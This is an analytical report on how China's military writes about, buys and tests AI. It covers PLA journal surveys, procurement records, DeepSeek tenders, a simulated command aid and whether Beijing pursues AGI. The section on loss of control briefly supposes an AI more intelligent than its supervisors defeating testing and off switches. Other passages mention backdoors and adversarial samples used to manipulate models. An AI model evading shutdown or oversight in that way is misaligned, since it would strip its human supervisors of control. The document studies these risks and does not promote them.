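The earliest of the four is *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021), from CNA, an American non-profit that does research for the US Navy. It covers 52 articles that six Chinese news outlets published between 18 October 2017, the day Xi told the Party Congress to speed up intelligentization, and 1 December 2020. Pollpeter and Kerrigan searched for "military intelligentization" and "intelligent warfare" and coded each article by theme. About seven in ten came from *PLA Daily*.

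Of the 52 articles, 34 discussed cooperation between people and machines, one of the most common themes, and 31 discussed data, algorithms or computing power. The authors wrote more about swarms than any other kind of unmanned operation. They had not yet agreed on a definition of intelligent warfare or on some of its basic features. For example, one expected wars of attrition between swarms, while others thought AI would make each unit so effective that an army would need fewer units.

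For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) searched China's main academic journal database for articles from 2020 to 2022 that paired AI or machine learning with terms such as weapons, deterrence and strategic stability. He read 130 articles and studied 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of the 59, defence-industry engineers 16 and academics at civilian universities 12.

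The surveyed authors wanted AI mainly for better sensing, more precise strikes and quicker decisions. Most thought the United States was ahead in military AI, while many American officials feared that China was overtaking it.

Takagi read every article on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023, so he can give the share that dealt with military AI, which the other surveys can't. Of about 370 articles, 132 did, or just over a third. Forty of those discussed helping commanders make decisions, 27 unmanned weapons, 14 cognitive-domain operations and 10 awareness of the battlefield. The theorists were also suggesting uses for ChatGPT by then, including searching open sources and writing training scenarios.

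Wang and colleagues reviewed 16 journals, along with newspaper and television reports, from January 2024 to July 2025 and found far more work on weapons and kill chains than on logistics. Writers on logistics wanted AI to predict breakdowns and aircraft fuel needs and to run warehouses. Some hoped humanoid robots would repair equipment at the front, carrying 3D printers to make spare parts.

The last two surveys do not show that the PLA lost interest in command and turned to kill chains, because they covered different kinds of writers. Takagi counted essays by theorists, while Wang and colleagues relied heavily on work by engineers, who are more likely to write about recognizing radar signals than about the art of command.

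| Survey | Texts | Main uses of AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollpeter and Kerrigan | 52 press articles, October 2017 to December 2020 | Human-machine teams, swarms | Not a theme, though a minority expected machines to replace people |
| Bresnick | 130 journal articles, 59 studied closely, 2020–2022 | Sensing, strikes, faster decisions | Authors called current AI "weak" |
| Takagi | 132 AI articles among about 370 in *PLA Daily*, 2023 | Decisions, then unmanned weapons | Remarks on AI surpassing commanders |
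| Wang and colleagues | More than 100 journal and news articles, January 2024 to July 2025 | Kill chains, then logistics | Not a theme, though some authors used large language models |

### Where general AI comes in

In the CNA sample, the few authors who expected machines to take over command came closest to the idea of AGI. One wrote of "higher-level AI" that would coordinate operations and set the pace of battle. Another cited AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, to argue that neural networks would eventually take people out of the loop. AlphaGo is weak evidence for this because it could only play Go, a game with fixed rules and a board that both players can see.

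The journal authors Bresnick read were more cautious. They described current AI as "weak", the usual Chinese term for "narrow", and suited to specific tasks with clear boundaries. They wrote that it could not reason about abstract ideas or reliably tell soldiers from civilians. Some thought this narrowness would hold back intelligentized warfare as a whole, at least for a while. These authors wrote before or just as ChatGPT appeared, and newer models have made part of their judgement out of date, particularly on abstract reasoning.

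These authors complained that AI is too narrow, but they mostly proposed remedies that would improve specialized systems rather than calling for AGI. They wanted larger data sets, learning methods that need fewer examples, closer teamwork between people and machines, and help from commercial firms.

The 2023 articles come closest to discussing general AI explicitly. According to Takagi, some theorists expected AI to progress from improving a commander's decisions to drafting whole operational plans, and then to dominating decisions from planning through combat. One argument for the last step was that a language model had outscored 90 per cent of candidates on the American bar exam and 99 per cent on a biology olympiad, so AI had a good chance of surpassing most commanders. Exams are a poor proxy for command, however, because commanders have to act on reports that may be late, wrong or planted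 by the enemy, unlike bar candidates, who are given complete questions.

Some writers also argued that a large enough model might develop abilities its designers did not plan, as ChatGPT seemed to have done, so it was a mistake to judge AI's military potential by what it could do at the time. Others replied that AI could approach human intelligence but not surpass it until the "technological singularity", the hypothetical point at which machines improve themselves beyond human understanding. Takagi does not count how many writers took each side.

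AGI is not among the themes in the most recent survey, by Wang and colleagues. This is fairly good evidence that it is not a major theme in the publications they surveyed, because they work in a RAND centre devoted to the geopolitics of AGI and had good reason to report it. They did find PLA-related researchers using large language models, which are general-purpose models, for wargames and robots.

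All four surveys mostly sorted texts by what AI would be used for, so their counts may not show how often PLA writers favored AGI. An article by an officer who wanted AGI to plan campaigns, for example, would have been counted under decision-making.

### The problems PLA authors admit

Data was the most persistent concern. The PLA lacks recordings of underwater targets and complex air combat. Exercises produce some records, but exercises are smaller and less intense than war. Bresnick also found complaints about more ordinary problems. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that units still kept some military data on paper and seldom digitized it, so other units could not train their systems on it. Others complained that the PLA kept poor track of the data it had.

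Combat data would not fully solve the problem, because someone has to label it. Suppose a drone photographs 1,000 objects that look like missile launchers, 300 of which are wood and canvas decoys. If analysts label all 1,000 as launchers, the software learns to treat decoys as real. Takagi found *PLA Daily* writers making the same point about reconnaissance reports and intercepted messages, which arrive unlabelled and mix true information with false.

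Better algorithms could get more out of scarce data, but the authors saw weaknesses in the algorithms too. A neural network trained on too few examples may fail when the weather or the enemy's equipment changes. An opponent can also exploit it with adversarial samples, inputs altered slightly so that the software misreads them. Many authors worried that nobody could explain how a network reached its answer, since a commander who cannot check a recommendation may ignore it or trust it too much.

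In the journals, PLA-affiliated and civilian authors also worried about the equipment the algorithms depend on. A vice chairman of China's sensor industry alliance rated Chinese sensors well below the best foreign ones in quality. Others wrote that data links lacked the capacity for drone video, that developers worked without common standards, and that nobody could test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet. A drone that passes its own tests may still fail as part of a swarm, so engineers have to test both the drone and the swarm.

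Officers' poor grasp of AI would remain a problem even if the AI systems worked. The PLA has long used the phrase "five incapables" for officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make operational decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. According to Wang and colleagues, PLA authors now want a standard AI curriculum and a library of teaching cases. One group suggested lending personnel to major civilian construction projects that use AI so they could learn to work with it.

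Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College wrote in *PLA Daily* on 31 December 2024 that users must ask the right questions and know the model's limits. This is probably the New Year's Eve article that argued against replacing commanders. No author in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample proposed using AI to make up for the "five incapables". Lim later found similarly that *PLA Daily* hardly ever supports replacing officers with machines.

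In 2023, *PLA Daily* writers warned that ChatGPT would answer at random on military subjects missing from its training data. By March 2025, the newspaper was telling officers to guard against AI hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. Some researchers feared that staff officers would miss errors no human would make, because they check plans for human mistakes. For example, a program might mistake a hospital's oxygen tanks for missile fuel and base a strike plan on that error.

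An enemy can also cause the errors deliberately. Two authors whom Wang and colleagues cite expected AI to "change the nature of the fog of war" but not remove it, because the other side would feed the AI fake signals, maps and videos. Scholars at the PLA's army research institute worked on assessing defences against backdoors, hidden weaknesses that let an attacker control a model. Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie of the Army Engineering University pointed out that an enemy could attack the computing centre or its power plant instead of the software.

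The writers in Bresnick's survey added that a military may not know an attacker is already inside its network, and that large stores of data are harder to protect. Some recommended a "zero-trust" network, which checks every user and device each time they request access.

These admissions show that the PLA is aware of AI's weaknesses. The problems they describe would also limit what AGI could do for it. A much more capable system might find software flaws and explain plans to inexperienced officers, but it would not put better sensors on ships or recover exercise records that nobody kept.

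### Why one survey found so little on loss of control

Wang and colleagues reported that PLA authors gave little attention to four problems that Western specialists often discuss: the spread of weapons of mass destruction, AI acting outside human control, political instability, and escalation. But Rong and Hu wrote about escalation and loss of control in *PLA Daily* in January 2025, midway through the period the survey covers.

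Wang and colleagues suggest three reasons for the silence. PLA researchers may not be interested in these risks or may not appreciate them, they may discuss them only in classified or internal journals, or they may leave them to civilian AI safety experts. The survey's appendix on method points to other explanations.

The choice of journals probably mattered a good deal. Judging by their titles, nearly all 16, including *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Control Theory and Applications*, cover engineering, computing or weapons. A researcher writing an algorithm that keeps drones in formation has no particular reason to discuss nuclear deterrence. The RAND team built its list by snowballing, following one source to the next, which tends to keep a search within one field. The list omits the Chinese journal 国防科技 (*National Defense Technology*), which supplied more of Bresnick's 59 articles than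 any other, although the team cites a few articles from it. The team could read only the abstracts of some articles, and a warning about escalation is unlikely to appear in an abstract.

Other searches found much more on escalation. Most of the scholars Bresnick cites thought that AI and related technologies could make pre-emptive strikes and arms races more likely. His search terms included "deterrence" and "strategic stability", so this result also depends partly on his choice of terms. Takagi did not select articles for those subjects but still found many warnings that operations could move faster than political decisions and that unmanned weapons could start a war by accident. In the CNA sample, some authors saw the ability to strike first as an advantage, and one called it the "eternal winning mechanism" of war.

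Source selection cannot fully explain the missing AGI article, however, because Wang and colleagues also searched *PLA Daily* by keyword. Their references include four articles from what appears to be the same column, and one of these, the order-dispatch proposal by Gao and Chen, appeared two days after Rong and Hu's article. The appendix does not list the keywords. The search could have missed an article that mostly uses "AGI" in English letters, or the team may have read it and judged that one article did not change their conclusions.

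This second possibility is reasonable because a sample can miss a rare topic. If 25 of the 2,513 *PLA Daily* articles that Lim counted for 2025, or about 1 per cent, had discussed AI escaping human control, a random sample of 100 would have missed all 25 more than a third of the time. The RAND sample was not random and consisted largely of technical papers, so it was even more likely to miss such discussion.

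The survey's categories also obscure some of the concern about AI risk. Three NUDT researchers wrote in September 2024 that autonomous weapons would make a "hegemonic country" more willing to intervene abroad. Wang and colleagues quote this under the heading of enemies who adopt AI, though it is equally a warning about instability. In February 2025 a PLA social media account also expressed fear of AI risk as criticism of the United States, faulting Google for loosening its limits on military AI and cautioning the United States against "opening Pandora's box".

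"Loss of control" can mean two different things. The *PLA Daily* writers in Takagi's survey mostly feared a weapon that malfunctions or attacks the wrong people. Rong and Hu also considered an AI that becomes more intelligent than the people supervising it. Better testing and a reliable off switch can reduce the first danger, but a more intelligent AI could defeat both safeguards.

The RAND finding on escalation, then, probably reflects the study's sources and categories more than the PLA's views. Its finding on AI that escapes human supervision looks broadly right, since the clearest exception is a brief passage by Rong and Hu. The scarcity of such discussion also weakens the case that the PLA takes AGI seriously in its planning. A military that expected to command machines as intelligent as its officers would have good reason to discuss how to keep them under control, though it might do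 so only in secret.

Wang and colleagues also found no PLA journal article specifically about making AI politically reliable, although civilian regulators have issued many rules on the subject. As the Party's army, the PLA probably does care whether its AI is loyal. The RAND team thinks the PLA may assume that any system it receives already meets political requirements. A widely shared assumption could go unmentioned in journals, so the lack of articles doesn't show that the PLA has overlooked the subject.

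### What counting open publications cannot show

Secrecy hides some kinds of work from the surveys more than others. PLA authors can publish a general method for tracking ships, but not the range at which a particular missile recognizes a destroyer. Bresnick notes that even authors inside the PLA may not know about its newest systems, and those who do are unlikely to write about them. A survey can therefore show that many researchers work on a problem but miss a laboratory that has solved it. It could also miss an important secret AGI programme that published no articles.

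Fear of punishment distorts the published record in another way. Because criticizing the PLA can damage a career, Bresnick counted recommendations as signs of weakness. For example, he took a call for better underwater sensors as evidence that existing ones were inadequate. This inference is sensible but not always right, because engineers everywhere ask for better sensors, sometimes in the hope of winning a grant.

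Newspapers have the opposite bias, towards success. Before the military parade of September 2025, several state outlets praised the participating forces as highly intelligentized. One of the three examples in *People's Daily* was the use of simulation to rehearse the parade. When "intelligentization" is used this broadly, it reveals little about how the PLA would fight.

Some press articles are also wrong about technology. One author in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample cited unnamed media reports that the US military had used a brain-control weapon to make Iraqi insurgents surrender in 2007. Counting articles gives that one the same weight as a careful one. Pollpeter and Kerrigan warn that their sources may not describe technology accurately.

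It is also hard to judge how much weight to give articles in academic journals. Wang and colleagues could not use citations to judge which papers mattered, because the papers were too new. Twenty articles on swarm formations may exist because one project was funded or because formations are convenient to simulate.

The gap between what PLA journals describe and what the PLA does is widest for combat. Wang and colleagues found detailed Chinese media reports on AI in warehouses, including particular units and how they used it, while PLA writing on faster OODA loops stayed conceptual. The PLA either had little to show or preferred not to show it. They also cite a state television report from January 2026, after their survey period, of NUDT researchers testing swarm algorithms on real drones, so at least some of this work has reached testing. They leave to future research how often this happens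 and how many years it takes. Other CSET researchers have collected contract records, which come closer to answering this because they show what PLA units were prepared to pay for.

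## What the PLA buys, tests and fields

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a CSET study (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), collects 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. The 2,090 contracts with a listed price were worth $535.5 million in all, or about $256,000 each on average. China's military spending is usually estimated at several hundred billion dollars a year, so these contracts made up something like a thousandth of what the PLA spent over the two years.

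The researchers' "AI-related" category includes language and vision models, drones, virtual-reality trainers, logistics software and factory robots. They sorted the notices with keywords and a language model, then checked a subset by hand. Some notices are also worded to conceal what the PLA was buying. For example, Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an won almost $700,000 for the "Design and Verification of a Certain Model Algorithm", where "certain" (某) is the usual Chinese way of leaving out a sensitive name.

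### Who wins the contracts, and for what

Of the 3,789 organizations that bid, 1,560 won at least one contract, and McFaul and colleagues studied the 338 that won at least two. State-owned arms makers received about 63 per cent of the known value of the contracts won by these 338. China Electronics Technology Group won 90 contracts, the most of any state company. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won 92, though these were much smaller on average.

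Companies that report no state ownership made up 243 of the 338 and won 764 contracts, more than the state firms or the universities and institutes. Their average contract was worth about $170,000, against $747,000 for a state firm. This classification depends on what companies disclose. iFlytek Digital, which won the most contracts of these firms, with 20, was a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, and iFlytek executives were among its new owners.

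The named projects are mostly narrow. Harbin Engineering University won a contract for a model that reassigns tasks within a formation of underwater drones. The Academy's Institute of Automation studied algorithms that pick out magnetic anomalies, which can reveal a submarine. iFlytek Digital won contracts for a speech and translation system and for a decision aid. An institute in Nanjing won $5.1 million, one of the larger sums the study mentions, to build a system for pooling and using large amounts of data.

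The number of awards published between May and December rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, an increase of about 20 per cent, although McFaul and colleagues give it as 16. The value of the awards rose by 12.5 per cent. An earlier CSET study, summarized in CSET's *Military-Civil Fusion*, examined nearly 350 AI equipment contracts from 2020. The difference between the two counts does not show how much purchases have grown, because the earlier study counted only equipment and included purchases by state arms makers as well as the PLA.

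Requests for proposals, in which a unit asks companies to bid, contain more technical detail than awards. Probasco and colleagues read a large subset of more than 9,000 requests from the same two years. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others wanted software that matches intelligence reports by target location, finds American ships and submarines, or counters American satellites.

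Most of these requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which the researchers take as a sign of experimentation and rapid prototyping. These terms also suggest that the units expected suppliers to adapt existing technology, since a company with a few months and a few hundred thousand dollars can retrain a ship-recognition program but cannot do much basic research. However, a request shows only what a unit wanted, and even an award doesn't show that the supplier delivered a working product.

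### Specialized systems on trial and on show

In NUDT swarm tests that Chinese state television reported in January 2026, one operator supervised about 200 drones. That number doesn't measure whether the swarm could keep its formation and share out targets under jamming, as a military swarm would have to. Chinese companies already fly thousands of drones from a single computer in light shows, but those drones follow a choreography, with good satellite navigation and no one trying to stop them.

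The ratio limits human control over individual drones. If each drone needs one decision every ten minutes and the operator takes ten seconds over each, the operator can make 60 decisions in ten minutes. The other 140 of the 200 drones would wait or act without approval. One person can supervise a swarm of this size but can't approve each drone's choices, and would have to approve targets in groups or set rules beforehand.

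The AI air-defence aid reportedly aboard the frigate *Qinzhou* is closer to ordinary service because it is on a warship. Air defence suits specialized software because radar supplies a steady stream of data and the crew has seconds to respond. But the *Qinzhou* may be carrying a trial version, so its presence there doesn't show that the navy has adopted it for other frigates or that the aid would cope with a saturation attack.

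Far more equipment has appeared on display. The Decoder reported that the PLA showed unmanned ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones, and autonomous combat aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets at the September 2025 parade in Beijing. Defense One reported that Norinco exhibited nine combat systems besides its precision-strike system at the 2024 Zhuhai Airshow. One was a brigade that combines new armoured vehicles with swarming drones, loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) and electronic warfare.

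A parade is good evidence that a vehicle exists and that the leadership wants foreigners to see it, but it is poor evidence about AI, because spectators cannot tell whether software is steering a drone, a soldier is steering it by radio, or a lorry is carrying it. Arms fairs are weaker evidence still, because exhibitors are trying to sell. Chinese analysts' claim that Norinco's kind of brigade surpasses American ones in digitization is also weak evidence, because the two forces have not fought each other.

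These systems are all specialized, as far as anyone can tell from outside.

### Language models in tenders and journals

General-purpose models entered PLA purchasing soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. The PLA favoured DeepSeek, although many other models were available. 王, in *中共促進 AI 軍事應用之軍民融合策略初探*, a chapter from Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, cites a Chinese government institute's count of 1,509 large models from 360 Chinese companies by July 2025. Reuters, in a report in the Taipei Times (2025), found a dozen PLA tenders that year that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen, Alibaba's rival model. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published that October, found dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months that called for tools based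 on DeepSeek. Neither figure measures total demand, because each depends on which documents the researchers could find.

*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 article by McFaul and Bresnick, describes some of the PLA's requests. In August 2025 a unit asked for a DeepSeek system that would translate, answer questions, draft documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another request was for DeepSeek to be built into the control system for a group of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui wanted a cyber training range that would work with DeepSeek and other large models and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

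DeepSeek and Alibaba publish many of their models for anyone to download, so a supplier can install one on a unit's own computers, connect it to the unit's documents and perhaps train it further on military examples. Most of the work is connecting the model to the unit's data and equipment. For example, an engineer has to link a chatbot to drone data before it can locate the unit's drones, and somebody has to give it access to the control software before it can move them.

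PLA journals show the same approach at a smaller scale. *大语言模型在军队信息服务工作中应用探索* (2025), a paper on using language models in the military's information services, addresses the complaint that officers and soldiers write news items and official documents badly. Its researchers collected more than 500 pieces of military news and used them with ChatGLM2-6B, a Tsinghua University model small enough to run on one ordinary graphics card. In *基于大语言模型的想定生成设计与实现*, Hu Zhongqi, Dong Zhiming and colleagues (2025) had a language model generate scenarios for combat simulations. Writing these scenarios by hand is slow, and staffs find the results hard to reuse. The team came from the Army Academy of Armored Forces, two numbered PLA units and the army staff, so serving units had some part in the work.

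Researchers also combine the two kinds of AI. In *Construction Approach of LLM-empowered Tactical Wargame*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose combining a large language model with the small programs that usually play wargames, including those based on fixed decision rules or reinforcement learning. The small programs are expensive to build and adapt badly to new situations. A language model can interpret situations nobody programmed for, but it is slower and may propose moves the rules forbid, so it makes sense to leave the moves to the small programs.

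McFaul and Bresnick add that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese laboratories reportedly distilled some of their models from American ones, meaning they trained them on the American models' answers to gain some of the same abilities at much lower cost. One PLA laboratory asked for hardware to run "DeepSeek-70B". This is probably the version of R1 that DeepSeek made by training Meta's openly published Llama model on R1's answers, in which case the laboratory was planning to use a model built on an American one.

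If the PLA can download a model distilled from leading American ones, it gets some of the benefit of a breakthrough without making one. But the copy arrives later and is usually weaker, and American companies can make distillation harder, so a large and sudden American lead could still hurt the PLA.

### The battalion "digital chief of staff"

The best-known test of a general-purpose model in a Chinese command post involved NUDT's decision aid, which helped a team in a simulated beach landing. The paper on the test appeared in the Chinese journal *Command Control and Simulation*, according to CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026). Most foreign accounts draw on the *South China Morning Post*'s report, and they disagree about the paper's findings.

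These reports use the 43 per cent figure in at least two ways. Focus says the AI makes decisions 43 per cent faster than people. Digi24 opens with the same claim but later says the command team acted 43 per cent faster "than before", which would compare officers with and without the system. The first version suggests that the system might replace officers, while the second describes a better staff tool.

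The 43 per cent figure could be a cut in decision time or an increase in decision speed. For a ten-minute decision, the first would leave 5.7 minutes and the second about 7. La República's *China prueba una IA militar que toma decisiones en combate más rápido* (2026) reports that response time fell by almost half, which fits the first reading.

The accounts also differ on how much the system did by itself. Digi24 and Focus report that, after detecting that the enemy's reserves were missing, it recommended sending reconnaissance units to look for them. La República reports that it assigned the units itself. An officer can reject a recommendation, so the test put a machine in command only if La República's account is right.

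It is also unclear whether any battalion uses the system. According to the *Post*'s opening lines, reproduced in 1001rss' *China deploys new battlefield AI in command tent. It outsmarts everyone*, the military is "reportedly" deploying it alongside battalion commanders. CW Pakistan's headline omits "reportedly". La República describes a test and then states that the program already works inside command platforms, but this could refer to an experiment on a real platform rather than use by ordinary battalions. The system's developers admit that it relies heavily on historical data and may struggle with unprecedented situations.

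A press account of a paper in this journal, which belongs to a research institute of the state shipbuilder, has been disputed before. In January 2024 the *Post* reported that a Chinese military laboratory had connected its AI to commercial language models, and Baidu's shares fell 11.5 per cent in a day, cutting the company's value by about HK$36 billion. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* argued that the journal paper established no link between Baidu and the PLA. The researchers did work for a PLA university, so the military was interested in such models even if it had no link to Baidu.

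The decision aid is therefore good evidence that NUDT can build a useful staff tool around a language model and test it in simulation, but weak evidence that the PLA has fielded one. The claim that it beat five officers at command cannot be verified without the original figures.

### Requests for Nvidia chips

Some PLA laboratories want American chips to run these models. In May 2025 one of them requested sixteen Nvidia H100s, which companies need a US licence to sell to China. McFaul and Bresnick report that the laboratory wanted them to model how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors, with the help of DeepSeek and Qwen models. Two months later another request was for a server with Nvidia H20s, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, for a simulation system. In July 2024 a unit had asked to rent ten million core hours on a supercomputer, enough to keep 1,000 processor cores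 busy for more than a year, from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia V100s or A100s.

Sixteen H100s are useful for adapting a model but far too few to train a frontier one. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs 140 gigabytes of memory. An H100 has 80, so two chips can hold one copy and sixteen can hold eight. Companies train frontier models on at least thousands of chips.

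Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that at least seven university laboratories that work with the military had also tried to get advanced chips from Nvidia. Internetua names Beihang University and Northwestern Polytechnical University among the institutions. Both belong to the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities with close ties to the arms industry, and Northwestern Polytechnical won 33 of the contracts in the CSET study. The reported attempts do not show that the universities received the chips, and universities also use such chips for civilian research.

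Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because they might be a security risk. But McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, which show that some units were willing to use it. They also found many documents that require domestic technology, and they cannot estimate how many American chips the PLA uses. They favour bills to restrict chip sales, which a congressional committee took up days after they wrote, and they chose examples that support their case. The examples are still specific enough to be persuasive about demand.

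### Nothing public that aims at AGI

Sorted by the kind of AI involved, the main examples look like this.

| Example | Kind of AI | How far the public evidence goes |
|---|---|---|
| Software for underwater drone formations | Specialized | Contract awarded |
| Control of more than 80 aircraft | Specialized | Requested |
| One operator with about 200 drones | Specialized | Trial on real drones |
| Air-defence aid on the *Qinzhou* | Specialized | Reported aboard one ship |
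| Combat drones in the 2025 parade | Specialized, as far as outsiders can tell | Displayed |
| DeepSeek for translation and flight paths | Adapted general-purpose model | Requested |
| ChatGLM2 for military documents | Adapted general-purpose model | Research paper |
| "Digital chief of staff" | Adapted general-purpose model | Simulation; reports of deployment conflict |

None of these projects aims at AGI. The closest one Probasco and colleagues describe is a requested system that would coordinate "general and domain-specific intelligent models" across video, images, speech, text and code. It would use large foundation models, the general-purpose models that companies build products on, to help officers follow events from news and government sources. The task is broad, but the system would combine existing models.

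A search for 通用人工智能, which can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI, would produce false positives. Sun Yifeng and colleagues (2024), from a PLA university in Zhengzhou, list it as a keyword in *基于大模型的态势认知智能体*, but the paper describes an agent that interprets the battlefield using an adapted general-purpose large model, with components for memory, planning, execution and evaluation.

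Funding for outside research follows a similar pattern. In September 2026 NUDT's national laboratory for big data and decision-making (大数据与决策国家级重点实验室) invited proposals on twelve topics in its *2026 年度开放基金指南* (2026). About five concern labelling, cleaning and judging data, the weakness PLA authors complain about most. Others concern software agents that improve themselves at data analysis, and groups of agents that draft plans and make decisions together with people. The laboratory applies the term "self-evolving" to agents for particular jobs such as labelling data, and no topic has AGI in its title. One laboratory's guide doesn't represent the whole PLA, but a laboratory devoted to military decisions is a likely place for work on AGI to appear.

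### What classified programmes could hide

The contract data is all unclassified and certainly misses important programmes. Probasco and colleagues found no request for a major weapons system among more than 9,000 documents, yet the PLA paraded autonomous combat aircraft a few months after the period they studied. It must have bought those aircraft through channels the researchers could not see. McFaul and colleagues note that success with a public contract can lead to invitation-only work, so a small public award may precede a larger secret one.

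The documents are also hard to check. Probasco and colleagues don't cite individual requests, partly because the documents are no longer online, so other researchers have to rely on their selection and translations. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, a chapter from the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American research organization, concludes that nobody can accurately measure from open sources how far AI has spread through the PLA's forces.

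A secret AGI effort is therefore possible, but it would be harder to hide completely than a secret missile because it would need thousands of advanced chips, a great deal of electricity and many of the country's best AI engineers, most of whom work for companies. McFaul and Bresnick believe that commercial laboratories, not the government, build China's most capable models. A hidden programme would thus more plausibly be an arrangement with one of these companies, and such an arrangement might leave no trace in PLA purchasing.

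The PLA also seems to apply secrecy unevenly. Its units openly asked for deepfake tools and for ways to find American submarines and carry out cyberattacks, apparently because they wanted bids from commercial firms that don't hold secret contracts. Units that wanted help with AGI would have had the same reason to advertise. The lack of such requests makes it unlikely that ordinary PLA units are pursuing AGI, but it is much weaker evidence against a programme run directly by the top leadership.

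## Whether Chinese policy and Chinese laboratories aim at AGI

If China builds AGI, a company or a civilian institute will probably do it, and the PLA will receive it afterwards, much as it already gets its language models. Civilian policy therefore shapes what AI the armed forces will have. A government that mainly wants AI in factories and offices will have cheap models, many robots and plenty of engineers who can adapt them, all of which suit an army that relies on specialized systems.

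### The AI Plus plan

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the AI Plus plan in August 2025. It covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. The State Council wants adoption of new intelligent devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, and expects China to have an "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society" by 2035. The wording leaves unclear whether these percentages refer to people, companies or devices, so a workshop whose owner asks a chatbot about taxes might count the same as one run by robots.

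These targets measure how widely people use AI, so China could meet them without better models than those of 2025. The plan sets no date for AGI and no level of ability that models must reach, and defence isn't one of its six fields. Its call for scientific foundation models and AI-driven research comes closest to Rong and Hu's idea of an AI that speeds up science, but a program that predicts protein shapes would meet that call.

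### Chan's case that Beijing wants something else

Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI. In his view, they want a general-purpose technology that will strengthen a wide range of industries and services. He describes China as running several races at once, for more efficient models, wider adoption and AI in physical machines.

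Each of these has visible results. Chinese laboratories store a model's numbers less precisely so that it needs less memory, and release many models for anyone to download. The robot maker Unitree says it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and a new $138 billion state venture fund has "embodied AI" (AI in robots and other machines) as a key target. Chan does see a programme like the Manhattan Project in China, but it aims to make the country self-sufficient in semiconductors.

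Beijing's treatment of American chips suggests it isn't in a hurry to reach AGI. When Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. If China's leaders believed the first country to reach AGI would win, they would have had good reason to buy every chip on offer. The import limits don't rule out an AGI goal, since Beijing may want to get there on Chinese hardware.

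Chan's claim is still too strong in one respect. He singles out embodied AI and semiconductors in China's new Five-Year Plan, but the plan, which the legislature approved a month before he testified, also has a line about AGI.

### Johnson's case and his documents

The opposing view is that AGI is central to China's AI strategy. Its best-known advocate is Matthew Johnson, a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organization. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025), he calls AGI a top-priority project that has moved since 2017 from an implicit objective to an explicit one.

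He also argues, against the view that Beijing cares only about applications, that adoption and frontier research support each other. Selling AI services brings in money and gives the Party legitimacy, while breakthroughs free China from foreign technology and open a path to AGI. This argument is reasonable, but it only shows that adoption targets are compatible with an AGI goal. His case for that goal therefore depends on what 通用人工智能 means in his documents, since the term can refer to either AGI or general-purpose AI.

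| Document | The wording at issue | Likeliest meaning |
|---|---|---|
| State Council AI plan, July 2017 | 通用人工智能, in a line on mathematical models and theory | General-purpose AI |
| Xi at the Politburo, October 2018 | Term absent | Frontier research in general |
| Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, 2020 | Term in the name; works on agents with core human cognitive abilities | AGI |
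| Beijing city measures, May 2023 | Term in the title and in a line on "new paths" | Mostly general-purpose AI; perhaps AGI in that line |
| Contests in Inner Mongolia and Anhui, December 2023 | Term in the names | General-purpose AI |
| Software centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2024 | Term in the name; studies large models | General-purpose AI |
| Shanghai notice, April 2025 | Term in the title; covers embodied and brain-inspired AI, among others | Unclear |
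| Xi at the Politburo, April 2025 | Term absent from the passages Johnson quotes | AI in general |
| Industry ministry meeting, June 2025 | 通用大模型 ("general large models") | General-purpose models |
| AI Plus, August 2025 | Term absent from the passages Johnson quotes | AI in general |

Johnson reads the 2017 plan as aiming at AGI partly because the plan calls for AI with strong "generalization" (泛化). In machine learning, a program generalizes if it works on data it was not trained on. Software trained to recognize ships in sunny pictures generalizes well if it also works in fog, but it can still only recognize ships. Johnson also writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the term 通用人工智能 (AGI), which conflicts with his own quotation from the 2017 plan.

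Johnson uses the 2017 plan to interpret later texts. Because the plan included generalizable intelligence under "new-generation AI", he takes Xi's use of that term in a 2025 speech as a tacit endorsement of AGI. But speaking of a broad field does not imply endorsing every research goal that a plan has listed under it.

Johnson's translation of the 2025 speech is also a problem. He renders Xi's instruction to the Politburo, 占领先机、赢得优势, as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". But 先机 means a chance to move first and doesn't imply that the chance is decisive. Elsewhere in the article, Johnson translates the same words as "gaining the upper hand". In its analysis of the same session, AEI, a conservative Washington think tank, comes to the opposite reading. It cites the state television headline, a call for the country to be self-reliant and keep an "application-oriented approach".

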